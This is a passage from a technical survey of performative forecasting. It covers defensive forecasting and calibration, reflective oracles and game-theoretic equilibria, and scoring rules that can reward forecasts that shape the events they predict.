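Vovk and colleagues' lemma states that the forecaster can choose prices so that the bettor's wealth never increases, even if whoever decides the outcome sees the price first and is trying to ruin the forecaster.

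- If S is positive at every price, announce 1. The bettor buys at the highest possible price, and S(1) × (y − 1) is zero if the event happens and negative if it doesn't.
- If S is negative at every price, announce 0. The bettor sells for nothing, and S(0) × y is zero or negative.
- Otherwise S is zero somewhere, by the intermediate value theorem. Announce such a price. The bettor orders nothing and gains nothing.

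The same theorem guarantees a fixed point when people respond smoothly to a forecast. Here only the bettors need to respond continuously, and the forecaster can see their orders. The outcome's response to the forecast may be discontinuous, and the forecaster needn't know what it is.

For the liar sentence at level 0.5, a continuous version of the exact bettor might buy one ticket at any price up to 0.49, sell one at any price from 0.51, and shift evenly from buying to selling in between. Its order is zero at 0.5, so the forecaster announces 0.5. The sentence is then false, so the forecast is off by 0.5, but the bettor holds no tickets.

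The forecaster can handle many bettors by adding up their orders and treating the total as a single order. If no bettor can go into debt and their combined wealth never increases, no bettor can ever hold more than the group's total starting wealth. Logical inductors apply this step every day to the traders' combined orders.

The lemma protects the forecaster from losing money but doesn't make its forecasts accurate. Suppose a bettor on the truth-teller sentence buys at prices above 0.5 and sells at prices below it, and the order changes continuously with the price. Vovk and colleagues' rule picks a price where the order is zero, so the forecaster announces 0.5 and is off by half. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) uses a rule that also satisfies the lemma, but it first checks whether the bettor would buy at a price of 1, and if so announces 1. With this bettor,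 that forecast is exactly right.

Later work widened the result. *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols* proves a version for outcomes that are points in a space of possibly many dimensions, so it covers several linked events at once. *Predictions as statements and decisions* weakens the continuity condition so that a tiny change in the forecast may sharply raise a bettor's payoff but may not sharply cut it. The exact bettor on the liar sentence still doesn't meet this condition, because if the sentence is false, the bettor gains 50 cents at a price of 0.5 but loses almost 50 cents at a price just below that.

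### Forecasting by correcting past errors

Perdomo and Recht describe defensive forecasting as bookkeeping, in which the forecaster chooses each forecast to correct past errors and uses no theory about the future. Their simplest example only tries to make the average forecast match the average outcome. If events have so far happened more often than forecast, the forecaster announces 1, and otherwise it announces 0. With a first forecast of 0, this amounts to repeating yesterday's outcome. After T days the two averages differ by at most 1/T.

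On daily liar sentences at level 0.5, this method announces 0, then 1, then 0 again. Each forecast causes the opposite outcome, so every forecast is as wrong as it can be, but the average forecast almost exactly matches the average outcome. Perdomo and Recht give an even more extreme example, in which a forecaster has to name a value that a quantity will stay below 90% of the time. The forecaster can meet this requirement without looking at any data by naming an absurdly high value on 90% of days and an absurdly low one on the rest.

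A better test looks at the errors made near each forecast. For every price p, Vovk and colleagues' algorithm adds up the past errors (outcome minus forecast), giving the most weight to those made at prices close to p. A positive total means events have happened too often after forecasts near p, so the forecaster should go higher. The algorithm announces a price where the total is zero, or 1 if the total is positive everywhere and 0 if it is negative everywhere. In their tests on 1,000 random bits, its forecasts were almost indistinguishable from those of Laplace's rule, which essentially uses the frequency so far. When they added 1,000 zeros and then 1,000 ones, its forecasts adapted fairly quickly to the zeros, then moved back up and lingered around 0.5, as if the random bits had returned.

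With the setting they used, a first forecast of 0.5 and daily liar sentences at level 0.5, the algorithm's next forecasts are 0, 0.25, 0.38, 0.44 and 0.47. The first sentence is false, which pushes the forecast down to 0, and the later ones are all true, which pushes the forecasts back up towards 0.5. On the truth-teller sentence, the algorithm starts at 0.5 and the sentence is false, so the forecast moves to 0 and stays there, where it is exactly right. The errors on the liar sentence never go away. Vovk and colleagues show that if the algorithm uses tests of arbitrarily fine resolution, its forecasts on Dawid's sequence approach 0.5, and no continuous test detects anything wrong.

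Foster and Hart call the corresponding property smooth calibration, which is measured by grouping nearby forecasts before comparing them with outcomes. Suppose a forecaster says 30.01% on 200 days, of which 10 are rainy, and 29.99% on another 100 days, of which 80 are rainy. The forecaster's ordinary calibration error is about 0.33. But it rained on 90 of the 300 days, or 30%, so the forecaster is smoothly calibrated. Against weather that follows Dawid's rule, a forecaster who says 50.01% on odd days and 49.99% on even days is also smoothly calibrated, because it then rains every second day.

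Foster and Hart prove that a deterministic method can guarantee smooth calibration against any opponent, even one who sees each forecast before acting. The method needs only a fixed number of past days and a finite grid of forecasts. Perdomo and Recht's version has an average error of at most √(2/T) after T days, or about 0.014 after 10,000 days. They also turn it into ordinary calibration by rounding at random, for example by announcing 0.52 as 0.5 four times in five and as 0.6 once in five. The rounding again works only if the outcome can't react to the rounded number.

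Smooth calibration does much more when people react smoothly. Suppose that each day's result is the same continuous function g of the forecast, such as a vote share that responds to a published poll. Forecasts near c are always followed by results near g(c). Smooth calibration requires those results to average near c, so c must be close to g(c). Foster and Hart conclude that most smoothly calibrated forecasts must be approximate fixed points. A pollster could therefore approach the forecast Simon was looking for without knowing how voters react. However, Foster and Hart note that finding general fixed points must be harder than ordinary calibration. The method also doesn't aim at the best fixed point, and Perdomo shows in a separate 2025 paper that accurate forecasts can be undesirable.

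### Is the continuity limit justified?

Vovk and colleagues defend continuous bets partly by arguing that an observer who can measure forecasts only to a finite precision can't detect the failure on Dawid's sequence. That seems right if the measurement contains some random error. Someone who tries to buy below 0.5 and sell above it, but misreads prices by up to a hundredth, will buy about as often as they sell when the true price is 0.5. On average, their order changes smoothly with the price. The argument is weaker for a price on a screen, because a program can read 0.4999 without error and act on the last digit. The forecasts in Foster and Hart's method also lie on a finite grid, where an observer can tell each value from its neighbours.

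Their other reason is that the betting strategies corresponding to the standard laws of probability are continuous. They conjecture that this holds for every natural result of the classical theory. If so, continuous strategies are enough to enforce what statisticians ordinarily mean by good probabilities, and requiring continuity excludes only tests designed around an exact threshold. A continuous strategy can also change as sharply as one likes, for example by switching from buying to selling as the forecast moves from 0.499999 to 0.500001.

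Vovk (2007), in *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting*, shows that limiting bettors and randomising forecasts are closely related. He starts with a bettor whose stakes may jump as the price changes, and smooths them to make them continuous. In a simple version of the idea, the forecaster replaces the stake at each price p with the average stake over all prices within a small distance δ of p. That average is continuous, so by the lemma it is zero at some price. The forecaster then announces a random price within δ of that one. The bettor sees the announced price, and their stake can still jump between prices, but on average it is zero and their expected gain is at most δ per ticket. This requires an outcome that doesn't react to the random part of the forecast.

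Each method therefore has to limit how either the bets or the outcome can depend on the exact forecast. With continuous bets, the outcome can depend on the exact price, but the bettors' orders can't change abruptly with it. Random forecasts let bettors use the exact price but require that the outcome not depend on it. If the outcome can depend on the exact price and orders can also change abruptly with it, the exact bettor wins at least 50 cents a day on the liar sentence at level 0.5, however the prices are chosen.

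The limit on bettors therefore assumes the answer for liar sentences, because their truth depends on an exact threshold and the limit excludes exactly the bettors who would act on it. If a forecaster prices such a sentence at 0.5 and loses nothing, this shows only that no permitted bettor could exploit the error, not that 0.5 was a reasonable belief. For events that depend on many people with varied thresholds, the limit does little harm, because the outcome changes smoothly with the forecast and smooth calibration already forces the forecasts to be nearly accurate.

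Readers who act on their own sharp thresholds are the most exposed. Perdomo and Recht prove that readers who choose the best action for each forecast will, over T days, do almost as well as if they had known the best single action in advance. Their total loss exceeds that benchmark by at most 2B√(2T), where B is the most that the outcome can change the loss on any day. With B = 1 and 10,000 days, this is about 0.03 a day. But the proof assumes that the difference the outcome makes to a reader's loss varies continuously with the forecast. Someone who takes an umbrella only when the forecast is 50% or more breaks that assumption. If the weather follows Dawid's rule and the forecasts alternate between 50.01% and 49.99%, this person carries an umbrella on every dry day and gets wet on every rainy one. Always taking the umbrella would be wrong only half the time.

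## Consulting an oracle about programs that consult it

Logical inductors handle sharp thresholds by limiting who may bet. Another approach uses no bettors and lets the forecaster answer at random when a probability is exactly at a threshold.

The idea comes from game theory. If two players know each other's source code and each runs the other's program to predict its move, neither ever finishes, because each simulation starts another. In *Reflective Oracles*, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano replaced simulation with queries to an oracle, an idealised device that may give answers no ordinary program could compute. The oracle answers questions about programs, including programs that query it.

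### The definition

A query consists of a program M and a threshold p, which is a rational number from 0 to 1. The oracle answers 1 or 0, meaning roughly that M outputs 1 with a probability above p or below p. M may flip coins and may itself query the oracle. If M is certain to halt and output 0 or 1, a reflective oracle must meet two conditions:

- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle always answers 1.
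- If M outputs 1 with probability less than p, the oracle always answers 0.

If the probability equals p, the oracle may give either answer, or choose between them at random with any odds. It draws afresh for each query, so two programs that ask the same question in this case may get different answers.

Some programs may run forever. Suppose M outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.2, and otherwise never halts. The extended definition requires the answer 1 at thresholds below 0.3 and the answer 0 at thresholds above 0.8, but doesn't constrain the answers in between. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) lets those answers vary in any way. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) requires a single cutoff between 0.3 and 0.8, with the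 answer 1 below it and 0 above it. The cutoff then serves as M's probability of outputting 1, which effectively divides the missing 0.5 between the two outputs. The rest of this section uses the stricter version.

Each answer compares a probability with one threshold, but a program can approximate the probability by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. If M outputs 1 with probability 0.8, the oracle answers 1 at thresholds 0.5 and 0.75, then 0 at 0.875 and 0.8125, then 1 at 0.78125. If a threshold equals the probability, the answer may be random, but the search still converges to the right value. No program can use the oracle to confirm that a probability is exactly 0.8, and this limit prevents contradictions.

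### Three programs that ask about themselves

By Kleene's recursion theorem, a program can obtain its own source code, so it can query the oracle about itself. Suppose a program does this at threshold 0.5 and outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability x, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − x.

- If 1 − x were above 0.5, the oracle would always answer 1, and the program would always output 0.
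- If 1 − x were below 0.5, the oracle would always answer 0, and the program would always output 1.
- So 1 − x is exactly 0.5, and the oracle answers 1 half the time.

By the same reasoning, at threshold 0.8 the program must output 1 with probability exactly 0.8, so the oracle must answer 1 on 20% of queries and 0 on the rest.

Suppose a program asks the oracle whether its own probability x of outputting 1 is above 0.5, then outputs the answer (1 for yes, 0 for no). If x is above 0.5, x must be 1, and if x is below 0.5, x must be 0. The value x = 0.5 is also consistent.

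| Program | Probability that the oracle answers 1 | Probability that the program outputs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs the opposite, threshold 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Outputs the opposite, threshold 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Copies the answer, threshold 0.5 | 0, 0.5 or 1 | 0, 0.5 or 1 |

A program can't make the oracle wrong by querying it more often. If it asks three times whether its own probability of outputting 1 exceeds 0.8, then outputs the opposite of the majority answer, it still outputs 1 with probability 0.8. Only the oracle's chance of answering 1 on each query changes, to about 28.7%.

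Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor's prices for a series of liar sentences at level 0.8 also converge to 0.8. That value is an accurate forecast for the program, which outputs 1 four times in five, but no price for a liar sentence is accurate.

The difference arises because the oracle draws a fresh answer for each query, so a bettor who asks the program's own question learns nothing about the answer the program received. If both received the same draw, the bettor could buy a ticket at 80 cents whenever the answer was 0 and sell one whenever it was 1, gaining 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 80 = 32 cents a ticket on average. The oracle's forecast is accurate because the program reacts to a private random answer instead of the number 0.8. A newspaper forecast lacks this protection if its readers react to the printed number.

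The copying program resembles the truth-teller sentence, but it has an extra solution at 0.5, where the oracle answers with a fair coin flip and the program therefore outputs 1 with probability 0.5. A program can also imitate the bank run. It repeatedly halves the range that contains its own probability q until it can output 1 with probability f(q), where f is the bank's response map. A reflective oracle can then give it probability 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9. The definition of a reflective oracle doesn't favour the attracting points over the repelling one, so choosing among valid oracles requires some further standard.

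### Why a reflective oracle exists

The existence proof handles all programs and queries at once. It starts with two infinite tables. One lists the probability that the oracle answers 1 to each query, and the other lists a claimed probability that each program outputs 1. A rule turns any such pair of tables into a new pair.

1. For the query (M, p), the new entry is 1 if M's claimed probability is above p and 0 if it is below p. If the two are equal, any entry from 0 to 1 will do.
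2. For a program, the rule looks only at its next step. If the program halts, the new entry is its output. If it computes something, the new entry is the claimed probability for the state it moves to. If it flips a coin or queries the oracle, the new entry is the average over the possible next states, weighted by the coin's odds or by the oracle's entry.

A pair of tables that the rule can leave unchanged describes a reflective oracle. Step 2 never follows a program to the end, which avoids the endless simulations. Induction on the number of steps then shows that M's entry is at least M's chance of outputting 1 and at most M's chance of not outputting 0. These bounds are equal for a program that halts. A program that runs forever only passes the same entry from state to state, so the entry can take any value, which gives the oracle its freedom over such programs.

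An unchanged pair exists by the infinite-dimensional form of Kakutani's theorem, which requires each set of permitted new tables to be convex. The freedom at equality ensures this. However, applying the rule repeatedly may not find the pair. For the program that outputs the opposite of the oracle's answer at threshold 0.8, starting with an oracle entry of 0 and a program entry of 1, the rule moves the entries to (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 0) and back to (0, 1). They repeat this cycle without ever reaching the solution (0.2, 0.8).

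*Reflective Oracles* also proves that one can fix the oracle's answers to any chosen queries in advance and still make it reflective on all the others.

### Players who predict each other

With a reflective oracle, an agent can choose its best action without simulating anyone. Suppose it has two actions, 0 and 1, with expected payoffs u₀ and u₁ between 0 and 1. A helper program outputs 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2, which is above 0.5 exactly when action 1 is better. The agent asks the oracle whether the helper outputs 1 with probability above 0.5, then takes action 1 if the answer is yes and action 0 if it is no. With payoffs of 0.6 and 0.8, the helper outputs 1 with probability 0.6, so the agent takes action 1. If the payoffs are equal, the oracle may randomise, and either action is optimal.

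When several such agents play one another, each helper's payoffs depend on the other agents' actions, which depend on the oracle's answers about their helpers. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. *Reflective Oracles* proves that the agents play a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle is reflective on their queries, and that every equilibrium of the game arises from some reflective oracle.

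In Matching Pennies, both players choose heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. If heads is action 1, the matching player's helper outputs 1 with the probability that the opponent plays heads, and the other player's helper outputs 1 with the probability that the matching player plays tails. So one player copies the oracle's prediction and the other does the opposite, and the only consistent solution is for both to play heads half the time. If both players want to match, as drivers do when choosing a side of the road, each copies the prediction of the other. Both then choose action 1 with probability 0, 0.5 or 1, the same solutions as for the copying program. At 0.5 the drivers collide half the time, but an oracle that gives this solution is just as reflective as one that gives 0 or 1.

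Conversely, for a finite, self-contained set of queries whose programs each make a bounded number of queries, there is an ordinary game whose equilibria give the oracle's answers. The game for the program that outputs the opposite at 0.8 has three players. The main player receives 0.8 if it chooses 0. If it chooses 1, it receives 1 when the second player chooses 0 and nothing otherwise. The third player's payoffs are set so that, in equilibrium, the second player chooses 1 as often as the main player does. The main player is willing to randomise only if the second player chooses 1 with probability 0.2, which is also the oracle's probability of answering 1.

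These agents reach an equilibrium without any learning, because the oracle's answers determine one for them. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify the assumption that all players share one oracle. They suggest that the assumption may be more reasonable for people with a common culture, or for parts of a single mind.

### Players who have to learn

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that Bayesian players of a repeated game who don't know one another's strategies come close to a Nash equilibrium if each one's initial beliefs give positive probability to what the others really do. They called this condition a grain of truth. It is hard to guarantee because the best reply to a rich class of strategies usually lies outside the class. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the class of strategies that cooperate until some round, or until the opponent defects, contains its own best replies.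 It no longer does if we add tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move.

In 2016, Leike and colleagues solved the problem with the class of all strategies that a program with a reflective oracle can play. It contains every computable strategy and the best replies to beliefs spread over the whole class. Wyeth and colleagues, who include everyone from the 2016 paper except Fallenstein, say the earlier work did not fully prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's own problem, and they supply the proof. In Matching Pennies, Bayesian players with these beliefs who care little about later rounds end up choosing heads about half the time, even though a Bayesian player always has a best reply that isn't random.

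Earlier impossibility theorems seemed to rule this out. One, by John Nachbar, assumes that for every randomising strategy in the class, there is a deterministic one that takes only actions the randomising strategy plays with appreciable probability. The oracle's class breaks this condition because one of its strategies does, in round t, the opposite of what the oracle predicts for the t-th program, so it differs somewhere from every deterministic program in the list. Another theorem, by Dean Foster and Peyton Young, concerns games in which a tiny random amount is added to each payoff, so that the players are almost never exactly indifferent and have no reason to randomise. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable and excludes arbitrary real-valued changes, and that the oracle's freedom over non-halting programs can create exact ties. Their own result therefore stands, but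 it doesn't cover players whose payoffs vary by arbitrary small amounts.

The guarantee for Bayesian players also fails if they don't know the game. Leike and colleagues describe two players of Matching Pennies, one of whom repeats heads, heads, tails while the other always plays heads. Each is nearly certain that any deviation would bring zero reward forever, so neither deviates. The matching player wins two rounds in three, and either could do better by exploiting the other's predictable play. Their beliefs contain a grain of truth, but like the newspaper that always prints 0.9, they never see the results of the choices they don't make.

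Thompson sampling avoids this trap. A player draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best plan under that hypothesis for a while, and then draws again. Players who do this experiment enough that each one's chance of playing a nearly best reply tends to 1 in any computable game. They still don't learn what would happen in situations they never reach.

Oracles also help an agent that predicts itself. Self-AIXI is an idealised agent that forecasts its own future moves instead of planning them. Its original analysis assumed that the class of strategies the agent considers includes the agent's own strategy, but did not construct such a class. Wyeth and colleagues show that the class of oracle strategies has this property.

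### Finding an oracle by revising answers forever

No program can compute a reflective oracle's answer probabilities to arbitrary precision. If one could, another program could compute how likely the oracle is to answer 1 when asked whether that program outputs 1 with probability above 0.5, and then output the opposite of the likelier answer. Because this program is deterministic, the oracle would have to answer correctly with certainty, but its likelier answer would be wrong.

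Leike and colleagues show that some reflective oracle is nevertheless limit computable, meaning that a program can make guesses at each answer that converge to the right value, although nobody can tell when a guess is close enough. Their program lists all queries in order and searches through partial oracles. At stage k, it assigns a multiple of 1/2ᵏ to each of the first k queries, runs the programs they ask about for k steps, and checks whether the answers are consistent, allowing for rounding error. If they are, the search adds the next query and uses a finer grid. If no extension works, it goes back and tries a different partial oracle.

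Suppose the query about the program that outputs the opposite at 0.8 is among the first three, ignoring the limit on running time. The grid at stage 3 consists of eighths. With the rounding allowance of 1/16, an entry of 1/8 makes the program output 1 with probability at least 0.8125, so the entry would have to be 1. An entry of 3/8 makes it output 0 with probability at least 0.3125, so the entry would have to be 0. Only 2/8 remains, and the entries at later stages approach 0.2. For the copying program, the entries 0, 4/8 and 1 all remain, so the order of the search determines which one the oracle ends up with.

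The search can always continue, because rounding off a true reflective oracle gives an acceptable partial one. Each stage has only finitely many partial oracles, so the program revises its choice at each stage only finitely often.

Some reflective oracles can solve the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever halts, though people sometimes summarise the result by saying that none can. Leike and colleagues prove that no single program solves it with every reflective oracle, and their argument also shows that no limit-computable reflective oracle can help solve it. Suppose a program runs a second program and outputs 1 if the second program halts. If the second program halts, the oracle must answer 1, but if it doesn't, the oracle may answer anything, including 1. Wyeth and colleagues show that the oracle can give any answers about a program that never halts. So there is a reflective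 oracle that answers 1 about a certain non-halting program exactly when that program's input describes a program that halts. This oracle solves the halting problem, so it can't be limit computable.

### A forecaster that belongs to the class it predicts

An oracle gives probabilities for programs whose code the questioner already has. Kusum's August 2026 fellowship report, *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, studies a forecaster that doesn't know which program is producing the data. Solomonoff induction averages the forecasts of all programs that might be generating a sequence of bits, giving more weight to shorter ones. In its usual form, the averaged forecaster is harder to compute than the programs it averages. This remains true if the forecaster and the programs are all given a stronger deterministic oracle. With a reflective oracle, the forecaster is itself one of the programs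 it averages.

Because of this, rival hypotheses can use the forecaster's own predictions and change them. Suppose every even bit repeats the bit before it, while an adversary picks the odd bits. A rival can copy the forecaster on odd bits and follow the rule on even ones. The forecaster's total disadvantage against any rival, measured by the logarithmic score, can't exceed a constant that is larger for rivals with longer descriptions. The probability it assigns to the correct even bit must therefore approach 1. Ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail to learn this rule, as Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane showed by using the forecaster's own predictions to choose the odd bits. A normalised version does learn it.

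The same device turns bettors into rivals. If the forecast is 0.3, a bettor might stake enough on the event to multiply their money by 1.35 if it happens and by 0.85 if it doesn't. The corresponding rival gives the event probability 0.3 × 1.35 = 0.405 and its absence 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595, which add up to 1. The bettor's money has then been multiplied by the probability the rival gave to all the outcomes so far, divided by the probability the forecaster gave them. Since the forecaster's disadvantage is bounded, so is the bettor's wealth, provided a program can compute the stakes from the forecasts. Such stakes always vary continuously with the forecast, as in defensive forecasting.

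A forecaster built on a reflective oracle resists a large class of bettors, although the oracle's definition doesn't mention them. Kusum uses this to prove a form of calibration on every sequence, including those that react to the forecasts. The average error, weighted by any computable function of the forecast, tends to 0 if the total weight grows without limit. For logical inductors, Garrabrant and colleagues prove in general only that such an average keeps returning close to 0, but they prove convergence when outcomes arrive promptly enough. Kusum's forecaster receives each outcome before it makes the next forecast.

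If each day's event happens exactly when this forecaster gave it a probability below 0.8, the theorem implies that the forecasts converge to 0.8, much as defensive forecasts approach 0.5 on Dawid's sequence. A bettor who could tell exactly whether each forecast was below 0.8 would still profit.

The answer is better if the world uses the same oracle to make the comparison. Suppose a program produces each event by asking the oracle whether the forecaster's probability for it exceeds 0.8 and outputting the opposite. That program is among the hypotheses, so the forecasts almost surely converge to its true probabilities. Any forecast other than 0.8 would be wrong by at least 0.2, so from some day on the forecast must be exactly 0.8. The oracle then answers at random, and the probability of the event tends to 0.8.

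### What the traders add

A logical inductor is a program that produces prices every day, and its errors shrink only as traders find and exploit them. A reflective oracle satisfies its conditions completely from the start, but no program can supply all its answers. Suppose a program searches for proofs in arithmetic and outputs 1 if it finds a proof of an ordinary sentence φ, or 0 if it finds a proof of φ's negation. If either proof exists, every reflective oracle gives the right answer about the program's output at once, however long the proof is. A logical inductor may take a long time to bring its price for φ close to the correct value.

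If neither proof exists, the program runs forever and the oracle may give it any probability. The same is true of the matching program for the negation of φ. A reflective oracle can therefore give both φ and its negation a probability of 0.9, because it only has to be consistent about what programs output, and these two output nothing. If these probabilities were used as prices, they would allow a Dutch book. A logical inductor's prices can't converge to such values, because a trader who kept selling both tickets would exploit the inductor.

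## Scoring a forecast after the world has reacted to it

One way to give a forecaster a reason to be accurate is to bet against it. Another is to wait for the outcome and pay the forecaster according to a formula called a scoring rule.

### Why honesty usually scores best

The quadratic score for a yes-or-no event is 1 − 2(y − p)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0.7 earns 0.82 if the event happens and 0.02 if it doesn't. If the event has probability q whatever the forecaster announces, the average score is

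1 − 2(p − q)² − 2q(1 − q).

The forecaster can change only p, so it does best by announcing q. A scoring rule is proper if no report scores better on average than the true belief, and strictly proper if every other report scores worse. The quadratic and logarithmic scores are both strictly proper. Language models are trained to maximise the logarithmic score (here with the opposite sign, so that higher is better).

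The term 2q(1 − q) measures how unpredictable the event is. Even a perfect forecaster averages only 0.5 on a coin flip, against 1 on a certainty. This does no harm as long as the forecaster can't influence q, and as Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) point out in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, John McCarthy stated that assumption explicitly in 1956. If announcing p gives the event probability f(p), the average score becomes

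1 − 2(p − f(p))² − 2f(p)(1 − f(p)).

When a forecast is scored after the world has reacted to it, the forecaster can gain by making the event more predictable, even if the forecast becomes somewhat less accurate. Suppose a shop that could sell about 100 loaves a day bakes exactly as many as its forecaster predicts it will sell. A forecaster paid only for accuracy should predict ten, because the shop will then sell all ten every day.

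*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) showed in a model of yes-or-no events that strictly proper rules can reward experts for manipulating the world with their forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues studied the problem for arbitrary response maps. They call a forecast performatively optimal if it has the highest average score once its own effect on the event is counted.

### The bank run that scores best

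In the bank-run case, the forecasts 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would each come true, but none of them has the highest score.

| Forecast of a run | Probability of a run once announced | Average quadratic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.081 | 0.838 |
| 0.03 | 0.082 | 0.844 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.82 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.52 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.946 | **0.892** |

A forecaster that tries only to maximize its score announces that a bank run is certain. The run then happens 94.6% of the time, although a forecast of 10% would have been accurate. Announcing certainty scores better because a near-certain event is easy to predict, and this advantage outweighs the penalty for being off by 5.4 percentage points.

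The logarithmic score rules out announcing 1, because the penalty is infinite if the event then doesn't happen. But the best report under it is still about 0.97, which makes a run about 94% likely. The middle fixed point, 0.6, can't score highest under any strictly proper rule, because Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a fixed point between others always scores lower than at least one of them.

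### How far the best report strays from the truth

If the best report lies strictly between 0 and 1, a tiny change to it must leave the average score unchanged. For the quadratic score, this means that

p − f(p) = f′(p) × (p − ½),

where f′(p) is the slope of the response map at p. The error in the best report is the slope times the report's distance from one half. Where the map slopes upwards, the forecaster exaggerates, and where it slopes downwards, the forecaster understates.

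If forecasting p makes an event happen with probability f(p) = 0.64 + 0.2p, the only accurate forecast is 0.8, which has an expected quadratic score of 0.68. The highest-scoring forecast is 0.9, which scores 0.692 even though it makes the event only 82% likely.

The formula also shows that the best forecast can be accurate only if the slope is zero or the report is exactly one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general version of this result for smooth, strictly proper rules. For a response map drawn at random from a suitably spread-out family of smooth maps, with probability 1 no report strictly between 0 and 1 is both a fixed point and performatively optimal. The errors can still be small. If the slope is 0.01, the quadratic score never produces an error above half a percentage point.

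An honest forecast can score worse than a dishonest one even when the response is weak enough to leave a single fixed point. For any strictly proper rule and any p* strictly between 0 and 1, there is a map with a slope below 1 and p* as its only fixed point, on which some other report scores higher than p*. The map is f(p) = (1 − a)p + ap*, where a is small and positive. If a were 0, every announced probability would be correct, and some extreme announcement would score better than p*. A small positive a barely changes the scores, so the extreme announcement still scores higher. With p* = 0.6 and a = 0.1, announcing 1 makes the event 96% likely and scores 0.92, while the honest forecast of 0.6 scores 0.52.

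Their error bound covers other scoring rules too. Let G(p) be the average score of a forecast p that is accurate. Then the error of a performatively optimal report p satisfies

|p − f(p)| ≤ |f′(p)| × |G′(p)| / G″(p).

So the error is small if the forecast has little influence, or if the rule penalizes small errors heavily (a large G″) compared with how much it rewards extreme forecasts (G′). The error is at most half the slope for the quadratic score and about 0.22 times the slope for the logarithmic score. If the slope never exceeds some L below 1, the report's distance from the single fixed point is at most the error bound divided by 1 − L. In the example above, dividing the error of 0.08 by 1 − L = 0.8 gives 0.1, exactly the distance between the report of 0.9 and the fixed point of 0.8.

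Oesterheld and colleagues ran simulations with the quadratic score to see how large the errors typically are. For yes-or-no events they used straight-line maps with slopes from 0 to 1 and varied the position of the fixed point. The worst error grew in line with the bound up to a slope of 0.5, where it reached 25 percentage points. Above 0.5, where the best report is always 0 or 1, the worst error shrank because a steeper map makes almost any announcement nearly come true.

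For events with five possible outcomes, they generated 1,000 random linear maps and dropped 52 on which the search for the best report took more than two minutes. For the other 948, the average distance between the best report and the probabilities it produced was 0.100, and half of the distances lay between 0.042 and 0.138. A distance of 0.1 could mean, for example, overstating one outcome by about 9 percentage points and understating each of the other four by about 2. The position of the fixed point affected the error somewhat more than the strength of the influence did, and errors were larger when the accurate forecast was far from uniform. They conclude that errors above 5–10% are common in this toy setting. Random matrices are weak evidence of how strongly real forecasts move real events, so the figures describe the incentive to misreport and can't be used as estimates for newspapers.

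### Changing what the forecaster is paid for

Given the error bound, one way to reduce the error is to choose a rule where G′ is tiny compared with G″. If G′(p) = e^(Kp), the ratio G′/G″ is 1/K at every forecast. With K = 100 and a response map whose slope never exceeds 1, the best report is never off by more than one percentage point. Oesterheld and colleagues use rules of this kind to prove that, for yes-or-no events, a suitable rule can make the error arbitrarily small if the slope has a known bound.

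Such rules are hard to use. With K = 100, the penalty for a given small misreport is about 17 million times as large when the true probability is 2/3 as when it is 1/2. A human expert would earn millions for care near 2/3 and cents for care near 1/2, and a model trained this way might hardly learn to predict events with probabilities near 1/2. The paper also proves that every rule with a small error bound has this defect, and that the imbalance grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

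The exponential rule doesn't make the forecaster indifferent between fixed points either. In the bank-run case with K = 100, the best report is about 0.915, which makes a run 91% likely. The mirror-image rule, which uses e^(−Kp), moves the best report to about 0.094. Both rules elicit a nearly accurate forecast, but the sign of the exponent determines whether the bank is likely to fail.

The repair breaks down when there are three or more outcomes. If the possible outcomes are a run, a rescue and an ordinary day, the forecasts fill a triangle, and those with equal values of G form contour lines. A rule can penalize a misreport that raises or lowers G as harshly as one likes. It can't do the same for a step along a contour, because the penalty there depends on how sharply the contour bends, and a contour around the middle of the triangle must be gently curved somewhere. The proof constructs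 a world in which such a step shifts the probabilities toward higher values of G, where accurate forecasts score higher. Every proper rule then leaves an error at least roughly proportional to the strength of the forecast's influence.

Boeken and colleagues avoid this limit by scoring several outcomes together. The trouble with the quadratic score is that it mixes the forecast's error with the event's unpredictability, so they estimate the error alone. If the same forecast p goes out n times and the event follows in a fraction r of the cases, the penalty is

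(r − p)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1).

On average this equals (p − f(p))² for any number of outcomes n ≥ 2. In the bank-run case, the average penalty is zero at all three fixed points and 0.0029 for announcing 1, so a forecaster scored this way has no reason to announce that a run is certain. The method needs repeated outcomes, such as many similar banks whose depositors react in the same way, and it assumes that an accurate forecast exists. It also gives the forecaster no reason to choose 0.1 over 0.9.

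They also consider forecasts that depend on how people react, such as the chance of a bank run if the central bank lends money and if it doesn't. If the forecast affects the run only through that decision, both chances are fixed and an accurate pair of forecasts always exists. Ordinary scoring can still reward lying. In an example they adapt from Othman and Sandholm, a decision-maker picks whichever of two actions has the higher forecast chance of success. The true chances are 0.5 and 0.25. If the forecaster is honest, the decision-maker picks the better action and the forecaster averages 0.5 on the quadratic score. If the forecaster claims that the better action has only a 0.2 chance, the decision-maker picks the worse one and the forecaster averages 0.625, because the worse action's outcome is easier to predict. The false forecast is never tested, because the decision-maker doesn't take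 the better action.

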